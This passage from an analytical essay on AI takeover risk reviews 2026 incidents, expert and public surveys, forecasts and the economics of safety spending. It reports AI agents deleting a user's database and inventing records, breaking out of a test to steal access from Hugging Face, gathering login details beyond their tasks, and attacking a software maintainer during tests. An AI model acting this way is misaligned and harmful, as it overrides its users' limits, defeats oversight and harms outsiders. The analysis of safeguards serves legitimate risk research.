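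People have used the same tactic without AI. Between 2021 and 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan gained control of XZ Utils, a small but widely used open-source program, while apparently fake accounts pressed its tired maintainer to accept help. A conventional program could post messages that a person had written for such a campaign, but it would not start one on its own because it could not solve a puzzle.

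GPT-5.5, a weaker model, seems to have lacked the skill to carry out an attack more than the willingness. It never delivered one in AISI's 100 scenarios, where it usually stopped because it had met or expected practical obstacles. But it often continued an attack when the researchers placed it in the middle of Mythos 5's run.

| What happened | Would the missing safeguard have stopped it? | Could a less capable program have done it? |
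|---|---|---|
| Replit: deleting the database | Yes | Yes |
| Replit: invented records and false advice | No | A conventional program, no; a weaker chatbot, yes |
| Hugging Face: break-in | Full isolation, yes; monitoring, unknown | A conventional program, no; a weaker model, unknown |
| AISI: attack on the maintainer | No internet access, yes; an instruction, not reliably; monitoring, unknown | A conventional program, no; a weaker model, in part |

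No serious attack in the table has a clear "no" in both columns. That would require a highly capable system to defeat every reasonable safeguard, and in each of these incidents reasonable safeguards were missing. The safeguards that worked most dependably limited what an agent could reach. Safeguards that relied on the agent's cooperation, or on someone reading its reasoning in time, were less dependable.

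### What incidents without lasting harm say about a takeover

All three incidents were temporary losses of control, and none came close to a takeover. Lemkin recovered his data, AISI ended its runs within an hour of raising the alarm, and OpenAI stopped its agents once it had identified them. Shutting the agents down worked, but OpenAI didn't do so until more than a week after they had got out, the kind of delay Wiener worried about in 1960.

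The damage was small partly because of luck and one maintainer's scepticism, so it is a poor measure of the danger. It would also be a mistake to assume that the next incident will be worse. It is more useful to ask which beliefs the incidents should change.

An event supports one belief over another only if it was more likely under the first. One person might think good engineering will always contain AI agents, and another that containment will eventually fail. Both could have predicted that capable agents would break out of some poorly guarded test in 2026, so the break-in does little to settle their disagreement. It is much stronger evidence against the belief that agents would not attack outsiders unless told to.

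The replays also weaken Thorstad's suggestion that language models understand instructions too well to make crude mistakes. Like GPT-4o in his test, Mythos 5 answered questions sensibly, but it attacked anyway. A model can evidently identify an action as harmful when asked and still take it twenty steps into a difficult task.

The behavior of OpenAI's agents gives some support to Bostrom's argument about intermediate goals. OpenAI reports that some of them stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and login details that might be useful to the group, although nobody had given them a goal of acquiring power. They were stuck on problems that may have had no solution. Of the tasks they discussed on the board, 93 percent were among the 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved.

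But gathering access to pass a test falls far short of permanently disempowering humanity, and Thorstad's main objection was about that gap. The agents had narrow aims and often interfered with each other. Some refused to take part, and at least one tried to stop the transfer of private data. A takeover would need systems that pursue much larger aims for much longer, against people who have noticed and are resisting.

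The incidents are also weak evidence of how often such behaviour occurs. Two happened in tests with unusually difficult tasks and reduced safeguards, and AISI has seen no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. Replit's agent was in ordinary use, but its incident is one case among an unknown number of sessions. Other incidents may have gone unnoticed, as OpenAI's nearly did.

Future incidents would be better evidence about the risk of a takeover if they happened with the usual protections on. Sceptics would have particular reason to reconsider if agents kept evading control after their task was over, when doing so could no longer raise their score.

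## Surveys and forecasts of a takeover

Nobody can calculate the probability of a takeover from a handful of incidents, so estimates usually come from experts. Few surveys are about a takeover in the sense used here. Most are about the chance that AI will cause human extinction, which a takeover need not involve, or about when machines will outperform people at work, which could happen without a takeover.

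### What AI researchers expected in 2023

The largest survey of AI researchers is now three years old. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues in the previous year. Those who received a question about extinction saw only one of three versions:

| "What probability do you put on..." | Answers | Median | Mean |
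|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same outcome within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers. A writer can truthfully cite 16 percent to sound alarming or 5 percent to sound calm.

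The question about losing control of AI comes closest to asking about a takeover, but its answers are inconsistent with the others. Extinction caused by losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction caused by AI in general, yet its median estimate was twice as high. The 2022 survey had the same pattern, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Respondents may have given higher estimates because a specific cause is easier to imagine.

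Respondents were more doubtful about power-seeking, which is central to Carlsmith's argument. Of eleven traits that some advanced AI systems might have by 2043, "take actions to attain power" was the only one to which the median respondent gave less than an even chance. Respondents did not generally think work on preventing misalignment was more valuable today than work on other problems in AI. But 70 percent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that most researchers consider such work premature.

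Nobody seems to have published a successor on this scale. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, still cites the 2023 figures.

### When machines might outperform people

Grace and colleagues also asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047, which was 13 years earlier than in their 2022 survey.

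The most useful recent forecast is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute questioned its panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at prediction). It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much as human labour. Panellists gave the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the year they expected this to happen if it did.

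The median expert put the probability at 80 percent and the year at 2050. Superforecasters also said 80 percent, but their median year was 2047. News reports tend to give only the years, which leaves out the 20 percent chance that it will not happen this century. Combining the experts' medians gives a rough idea of the overall forecast:

- By 2039: 0.80 × 0.25 = 20 percent
- By 2050: 0.80 × 0.50 = 40 percent

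A system that met this definition might still need people to repair power lines and build data centres. It would be capable enough at tasks that confer power to meet Carlsmith's requirement, but the forecast is not evidence about whether it would use that ability against anyone.

People who build AI expect faster progress than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 percent of responding Anthropic staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of US adults. Both surveys took place in August, with 1,334 respondents among staff and 10,980 among the public, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. When the polling company repeated the question in September with 7,613 adults, the public figure was 44 percent.

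Inside knowledge of today's models does not seem to explain the whole gap. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that about a quarter of each group thought AI could already design, run and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. The groups disagreed mainly about how quickly AI would improve.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found a similar division. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, but academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

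### Personal estimates of catastrophe

Some well-known researchers give much higher probabilities than the 2023 median. One is Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. His September 2026 estimate appears in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites two higher estimates, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives the estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus are at the low end, and their March 2026 figure appears in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025).

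| Who | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | Human extinction or near-extinction from AI | By 2100 | About 3% |
| Hubinger | Human extinction from AI | Within a decade | Over 10% |
| Amodei | Catastrophe "on the scale of human civilization" | None stated | 10–25% |
| Irving | Human extinction from AI | None stated | About 50% |
| Williams | Human extinction from AI | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |

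These numbers are hard to compare. The catastrophe Amodei described could leave billions of people alive, and Williams described a world in which governments and companies do nothing. The estimates also cover different periods. If each risk were the same every year, 3 percent by 2100 would be about 0.04 percent a year, 10 percent in a decade about 1 percent, and 70 percent in three years about 33 percent. The highest annual risk is therefore roughly 800 times the lowest.

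*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gives an even wider range of estimates for the chance of an existential catastrophe, from 99 percent (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy) to effectively zero (the AI researcher Yann LeCun). The paper's survey also found that many AI experts knew little about the main concepts in AI safety. Some of them may therefore have rejected the takeover argument without knowing it well, though this doesn't show that the argument is correct.

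### What the public fears

The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent of US adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity* reports that the pollsters questioned 1,202 people between 24 and 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. The poll took place shortly after Coxon's resignation and a great deal of news about rogue agents.

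People can be concerned about a takeover without expecting one. When Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous agents harming humanity.

Common Dreams reported a Politico poll from the same month under the headline *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks down the answers of the 2,064 adults surveyed. Only 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, while 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one.

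Takeover looks much less prominent when people choose from a list of fears. Anthropic (2026) published a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans from November and December 2025, in which 64 percent picked job loss. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* reports that a rogue AI destroying civilisation came last, at 27 percent. Some of the difference between 27 and 73 percent may be due to the events of 2026, but a person can also be concerned about human survival and still worry more about work.

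Nobody seems to have asked experts to rank a takeover against ordinary software failure, the comparison Marcus and Bundy made. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 researchers how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next 30 years, but all eleven involved AI. The spread of false information came top, with 86 percent choosing "substantial" or "extreme". Grace and colleagues also couldn't tell whether respondents rated a scenario highly because they thought it likely or because it would be disastrous. A survey comparing takeover with software failure would need separate questions about likelihood and severity, because the dispute compares a likely harm with a disastrous one.

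### Forecasts that have already come due

Grace's team first ran its survey in 2016, the same year Etzioni polled his colleagues about superintelligence. The respondents expected AI to be able to write a good high-school history essay by about 2026, but pupils were already handing in essays written by ChatGPT in early 2023. They also expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant within about six years, which was too optimistic. Marcus's 2015 forecast that nothing very exciting would happen within ten years was also wrong, because ChatGPT appeared in the seventh year.

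The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In 2023, the combined forecast gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years, or by about 2050. In another survey in 2025, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30 percent. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #196* that Levent Alpoge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the prize problems, in November 2026.

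Even people who follow AI closely have underestimated its pace. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the longest software task AI could complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year, with length measured by the time a human expert would need. The expert median was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote up the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, had expected AI research to speed up by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's best guess for the speedup at Anthropic was a factor of about 2.

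Other forecasts have predicted faster progress than occurred. I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared the AI 2027 scenario, a detailed story of rapid progress towards superintelligence, with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than the scenario implied. Real work is messier than benchmark tasks, whose answers a computer can check.

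The sceptics of 2014 to 2017 underestimated how soon AI would write and do mathematics, but they were right that superintelligence was not about to arrive. Most of Etzioni's respondents expected it to take more than 25 years, so until 2041, only the arrival of superintelligence could prove them wrong.

### Whether progress has accelerated

If progress is speeding up, even a forecast from last spring may be out of date. The most striking evidence of a speedup comes from OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026. Language models first learn to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a vast body of text. Log-perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text outside its training data. Assuming natural logarithms, a log-perplexity of L means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of e^(−L), where "typically" refers to the geometric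 mean.

On a sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and the model that began producing major mathematical results scored about 0.76:

- e^(−0.99) ≈ 0.37
- e^(−0.76) ≈ 0.47

That gain looks modest for such a large change in ability, which is partly why nobody can predict future abilities from the scale.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the results of 13 models for METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster.

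This does not mean that AI is becoming more capable seven times faster. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although they were almost three years apart. Progress in between came mostly from later stages of training, especially in reasoning, which log-perplexity doesn't capture. The sample of code was also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact of measurement. Two broader indexes of ability show no such break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR hypothesises that models may differ in how well they use longer answers.

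There is also a fairly ordinary explanation for the break. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up this stage of training, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the rate should slow down again when the backlog runs out. OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to AI doing the work. But it says that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models, and that an avalanche of advances in this kind of training could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

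I would treat the record as a good reason to distrust distant dates, and a poor basis for naming a near one.

### Why the numbers are weak evidence

Small changes in wording can move a forecast by decades. Grace and colleagues asked some people when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The even-chance date was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, though the two should be close because occupations consist of tasks.

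The form of the question also mattered. People asked to name the year in which machines would have an even chance of doing every task gave an average of 17 years, while the answers of people asked for probabilities for fixed years implied an even chance after 34. Extinction estimates may depend even more on how the question is asked. Grace's team cites an experiment in which college graduates' answers differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked and whether they supplied the odds of other unlikely events for comparison.

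The Forecasting Research Institute revised the wording of its report *Introducing LEAP* after readers showed that the report had confused predictions of how panellists would vote with predictions of what would happen.

Results also depend on who answers. Only 15 percent of the researchers whom Grace's team contacted took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more or less likely to respond than others. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) illustrates how much selection might matter. People who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject gave a median answer of about 50 percent to a question adapted from an earlier survey, in which AI researchers had answered 5 percent. The wording and date differed somewhat, but probably not enough to explain a tenfold gap.

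A more basic problem is that nobody can check how well people estimate the risk of extinction. Weather forecasters can be checked against their record: if one gives a 10 percent chance of rain on a thousand days, it should rain on about a hundred of them. No such record exists or ever will exist for forecasts of extinction.

Waiting doesn't do much to show which forecast is better, either. Suppose one person puts the risk over the next decade at 10 percent and another at 1 percent. If humanity is still here in 2036, the first had given that outcome a 90 percent chance and the second 99 percent. The evidence would favour the second person by a factor of 0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1, which should hardly change anyone's mind.

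People on both sides also have interests. TecnoAndroid notes that Anthropic sells AI in a market where companies' values depend heavily on expectations of what AI will do. Its staff may sincerely believe in rapid progress, but they also work among people who believe in it and benefit if investors do. A warning about extinction can advertise a company's product or help a safety organisation raise money. Companies that want to avoid regulation benefit from the opposite message, and a writer who has called the danger absurd for ten years has a reputation to protect. These interests are a reason to look for evidence beyond anyone's stated estimate, but they don't show which estimate is wrong.

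### Prophecies and decisions

RAND's Vermeer objects that such predictions are prophecies, which seems right as a criticism of precise percentages. Hubinger's 10 percent is an informed person's judgement, and isn't the same kind of figure as a 10 percent chance of rain.

The usual reply is that a decision assumes some probability, even if nobody states it. A minister who has to decide whether AI companies must pass an outside test before releasing a model cannot wait for a reliable estimate. Whether she rejects the test because the risk is unproven or requires it to prevent a takeover, she is judging whether the risk is large enough to justify the cost, and stating a number at least lets other people challenge it.

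This reply does not improve the estimates, and people can misuse it to give a guess more authority than it deserves. A more careful approach is to start from the decision. *The Economics of p(doom)* asks what probability of catastrophe a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster economic growth. The minister could similarly work out how likely a takeover would have to be for the test to be worthwhile. She might then find that she would make the same choice at 5 percent as at 10 percent, but a different one at one in a million.

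## How to weigh a frequent harm against a possible catastrophe

A government may have to divide a fixed budget between safer software and research on controlling advanced AI. Economists usually begin such comparisons with expected loss, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. This lets them compare a harm that happens every day with one that may never happen.

Nobody has a reliable count of deaths from software faults, so the figures here are assumptions. Suppose that software faults kill 10,000 people a year and that a takeover would kill all 8 billion people alive. The expected deaths are equal if the yearly probability of a takeover, p, satisfies:

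- p × 8,000,000,000 = 10,000
- p = 0.00000125, or 1.25 in a million

Metaculus users' estimate of the risk of extinction or near-extinction from AI works out to about 0.04 percent a year, roughly 320 times as high. Someone who thinks a takeover is impossible will put the expected loss at zero. Deaths are also an incomplete measure, because a takeover could happen without killing anyone.

### What an extra unit of effort achieves

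The best place to spend extra money depends on how much it would reduce each risk, not on the total harm each causes, because no budget will eliminate either danger. Earthquakes kill far more people than lifts do, but a cheap brake on a lift may save more lives than a cheap attempt to prevent earthquakes.

Suppose spending the extra money on better software would save 100 lives a year. To save as many expected lives, work on AI safety would have to lower the yearly probability of a takeover by 100 / 8,000,000,000, or 1.25 in 100 million.

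The next table starts from a yearly takeover probability of 1 in 10,000, or 800,000 expected deaths a year, and changes one assumption at a time. The right-hand column gives the share of the takeover risk that the money would have to remove to do as much good as the software work.

| Assumption | Share of takeover risk to remove |
|---|---|
| Starting figures | 0.0125% |
| Software faults kill 100,000 people a year, but the money still saves 100 | 0.0125% |
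| The money saves 1,000 lives through better software | 0.125% |
| A takeover kills 800 million people | 0.125% |
| The yearly takeover probability is 1 in a million | 1.25% |
| The yearly takeover probability is 1 in a billion | Impossible, since removing all of it saves only 8 expected lives |

The total number of deaths caused by software matters only if it changes how many deaths a given budget can prevent. The probability of a takeover matters much more, because people's estimates of it differ by factors of thousands.

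The answer depends most on how much the money would lower that probability. With the starting figures, research that removed 1 percent of the risk would save 8,000 expected lives a year, 80 times as many as the software work. But research could also fail to reduce the risk, or increase it by helping companies build dangerous systems sooner. Its effect would also be hard to measure. A hospital can count overdoses before and after it installs an interlock, but nobody can observe a change of 1.25 in 100 million in the probability of a catastrophe.

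Expert judgement is a poor substitute for such a measurement. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated that pragmatic, cost-effective precautions would cut the chance of catastrophic outcomes from misalignment by 2030 by 8 percentage points, to 9 percent. If they are right, these precautions could remove nearly half the risk. But their estimate covers the combined efforts of organisations and governments, so it is little help in judging how much the next billion dollars would reduce the risk.

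The first money spent on a problem also tends to achieve more than the last. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Gordon and Loeb's 2002 result about protecting information. Under broad assumptions, an organisation should never spend more than about 37 percent of the expected loss on protection, because the last weaknesses cost the most to remove. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, so 10,000 deaths a year would be a loss of $100 billion and the limit would be about $37 billion. The result concerns security breaches, so this is only an analogy, but it is a reason to divide a budget rather than spend it all on the larger risk.

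Because of diminishing returns, it also matters how neglected each risk is. Companies have some reason to pay for software safeguards, because they can lose money without them, as Knight Capital did, but no company would bear more than a tiny part of the harm from a takeover. The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest of grant-makers, lists more than $500 million in AI safety grants for 2025 and about $1.8 billion expected for 2026. These figures are rough guesses with some double counting, and they leave out what companies and governments spend on their own work. Private investment in generative AI came to $33.9 billion in 2024, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Neglect makes it more likely that good projects lack money, but it doesn't prove that such projects exist.

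### Mistakes that people can correct

Expected loss leaves out whether people can recover from a mistake and learn from it. Although every death is irreversible, people can correct a bad policy on software. AECL added interlocks after the Therac-25 overdoses, and CrowdStrike added its bounds check after the outage. A takeover is lasting by definition, so nobody could add the missing safeguard afterwards. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, note that if superintelligence is dangerous, humanity probably gets only one chance to respond correctly.

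In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, whereas criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. For a technology that might cause human extinction, Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

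We can take a risk seriously on weak evidence and still require stronger evidence before taking expensive action. Emergency room doctors, for example, examine almost everyone with chest pain but operate on only some of them.

Nicholas Agar, a philosopher at Victoria University of Wellington, doubted in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (2016) that people would get only one chance to get machine agents right. He expected the first agents to form goals but pursue them badly. People would notice the bad behaviour and correct it. If a cleaning robot started ramming people, for example, its makers would reprogram it. Agar expected "plenty of opportunities for do overs" as agents slowly improved.

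The incidents of 2025 and 2026 partly support Agar's view, since agents misbehaved without doing much lasting harm and their developers added safeguards. But he thought agents would be easier to correct than teenagers because programmers could rewrite the faulty lines of code, and a learned model has no such lines. Small failures also help only if someone acts on them, and OpenAI missed several warnings before the break-in at Hugging Face.

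### Lead time

Work on a danger is premature only if a remedy would be ready well before the danger arrives if work started now. If a remedy takes 15 years to develop and the danger is 30 years away, people can wait 15 years before starting. If the danger is 10 years away, they are already five years late.

Nobody knows how likely a takeover is or how much harm it would do. The experts' median forecasts imply roughly a 20 percent chance that AI will outperform professionals in non-physical work by 2039. A 15-year research programme that began today would finish in 2041, so if such AI turned out to be dangerous, there would be about a 20 percent chance that the programme's remedy came too late.

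Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, argue that people who think there is plenty of time forget that safety methods may take even longer to develop than superintelligence. They compare waiting to buying a fire extinguisher when the house is already burning. They also quote the computer scientist Michael Littman, who takes the opposite view and likens designing specific protections now to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars.

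A reliable way to stop an agent, or a system for reporting incidents, would help with many kinds of failure, much as a fire extinguisher works on many kinds of fire. Detailed protections for a superintelligence are more like an airbag, which has to fit a particular car, so they may have to wait until engineers know how the superintelligence works.

Early work can also be more valuable because the knowledge it produces reduces every later risk. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and the development of stronger models. Over 18 months, its AI goes from automating programming to outdoing top experts. Shifting some computing power from customers to safety research, most of it early on, cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent in one scenario and from 25 to 14 percent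 in another. Gan took the starting risks from other people's judgements, so the model illustrates why timing matters and is not a forecast.

Software safeguards have a much shorter lead time. A programmer can write a bounds check in minutes, and each year of delay leads to about as many deaths as the last. This is a good reason to add the safeguards now, but it doesn't affect when slower work on something else should start.

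### How much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts his calculation with the official value of $10 million per life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US economic output (GDP) per person, which is about $85,000. He also points out that Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP to limit Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent.

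In his baseline case, AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The model's best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. Changing one input at a time gives:

| Change to the baseline | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
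| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
| The danger comes in 5 years | 16.9% |
| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% |
| The model also counts one future generation | 29.5% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with a range of inputs. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. Spending at least 1 percent was worthwhile in 65.1 percent of runs. In 33.1 percent, the best amount was zero, essentially because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school, puts 1 percent of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year. That is over 150 times the AI safety grants expected for 2026.

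The baseline result does not survive a simple check, however. According to Jones's own table, spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. For each person:

- Cost: 10 years × 15.8% × $85,000 ≈ $134,000
- Benefit: 0.33% × $10 million = $33,000

The cost is about four times the benefit. The model in the March 2025 draft appears to count the benefit of ten years' spending but only one year's cost. With the baseline inputs, even the first dollar would buy only about 41 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend would be zero.

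Jones's conclusion does hold if the risk is higher. At 5 percent, spending a year's GDP would lower the risk by 1.25 percentage points, which is worth $125,000 per person and costs $85,000 per person. The conclusion may also hold if early spending is much more effective than he assumed, which is plausible while the field is still small. His model is therefore better evidence of what the right amount of spending depends on than of a need to spend at least 1 percent of GDP.

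### Tiny probabilities and delayed benefits

In an expected-loss calculation, a large enough harm can make up for any lack of evidence. Someone who invents a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people gets 8,000 expected deaths. If the same person also counts trillions of future people, even a one-in-a-billion chance gives thousands of expected deaths. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary unarmed mugger who gets his victim's wallet by promising an astronomically large reward.

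Price replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This is a fair answer to anyone who compares a takeover to the mugger's promise, although those probabilities are guesses too. It helps less with choosing projects, because a single project will probably change the risk by only a tiny amount, which its supporters can easily exaggerate.

People also invent small probabilities to reassure themselves. Price recalls that NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle, while the agency's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. The Therac-25's manufacturer did much the same with its estimate of four in a billion.

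Counting only people alive today removes the largest exaggerations. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. An argument based on all future generations would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, so they think democratic governments cannot use it. Funders can also ask a project to explain how it would lower the risk and to test part of that explanation on existing models.

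Agar's main objection was that caution can mean giving up benefits. A morning jog slightly raises the risk of a heart attack that day, but its benefits can make it a sensible choice. He thought the same was true of AI, which might find patterns in cancer data that no human could. Suppose advanced AI would save a million lives a year. Delaying it for a year would then be worthwhile only if the delay cut the probability of a takeover by at least 1.25 in 10,000.

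This is a serious argument against a long pause, but not against safety research that causes no delay. Agar himself supported reasonable steps to reduce the risk. The comparison with jogging also leaves out consent, since joggers choose to risk their own lives, while AI developers would be risking everyone's.

His other reason for not waiting was that he expected progress in AI to solve the problem of controlling it. He compared this problem to extending the range of electric cars, which engineers could expect to do by continuing their current work. But engineers can measure a car's range every year and see it grow, while there is no comparable measure of how well people could control a superintelligence.

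### Whether fear of a takeover distracts from present harms

Bundy's claim that worrying about smart machines distracts from dumb ones is still common. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* calls for a return to present concerns, arguing in part that a flawed system connected to nuclear weapons is more likely to cause mass death than a superintelligent one. In November 2026, *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* argued that debates about hypothetical future systems systematically push aside questions about who owns data, who holds power and who benefits economically.

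Swoboda and colleagues break the distraction argument into premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet. The second is that these effects distract from real harms.

Swoboda and colleagues found little support for either premise. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rise in investment, and executives were powerful before anyone discussed extinction. In 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Even if all four effects were real, attention to one danger might increase attention to another. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs exist, and they give few political examples. One of them also works for the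 Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

Separating public attention, research money and lawmakers' time makes the argument easier to test, because a distraction could affect only one of them.

The best evidence is about public attention. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The catastrophic headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third.

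They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation. In the first experiment, people who had read them also rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing immediate harms. One result in the second experiment supported the distraction argument, because readers rated the expected impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of tests, this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The effect did not appear in the third experiment, which was the largest.

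These results count against the simple argument that frightening people about the future makes them care less about the present. But reading five headlines is very different from following the news for years, and people can rate every danger highly without giving anything up. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments also don't show what happens to funding and regulation.

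There is less evidence about research money. In August 2023, a few months after warnings about extinction made headlines, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League, which works on bias in AI. This was more than twice its previous grant. That November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms.

Researchers also still study present harms. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) found more than 2,000 papers on safety topics at top AI conferences in 2025, about 12 percent of the total. The most common subjects were false information and discrimination. Chalkidis and Søgaard did not count papers on loss of control, so its share cannot be worked out from their figures. Some harms are neglected for reasons that have little to do with fears of a takeover. Only 10 of about 18,000 papers dealt with cognitive and mental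 health, and they suggest that this is partly because of companies' incentives and the difficulty of measuring these harms.

Talk of existential risk most plausibly distracts from software safeguards by taking up lawmakers' time, because a parliament can hold only so many hearings. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, three of the four sessions on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The European Union still adopted new rules on software liability and security in 2024, when such talk was common. But it had proposed both sets of rules in 2022, before concern surged, so their adoption shows only that the surge did not stop them.

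These tests all compare existential risk with other harms from AI. None of them measured whether fear of a takeover takes attention from ordinary software safeguards, as Bundy's version of the distraction argument implies, so that version remains largely untested.

### Measures that serve both purposes

Baum (2016) argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that people don't have to choose between addressing near-term and long-term risks. He wanted AI researchers to value social benefit over technical progress for its own sake, study how to prevent harmful side effects, and help governments make better policy. For example, a drone that must not kill civilians and a future stock-trading system that must not attack people both need a way to pursue a goal without causing other harm.

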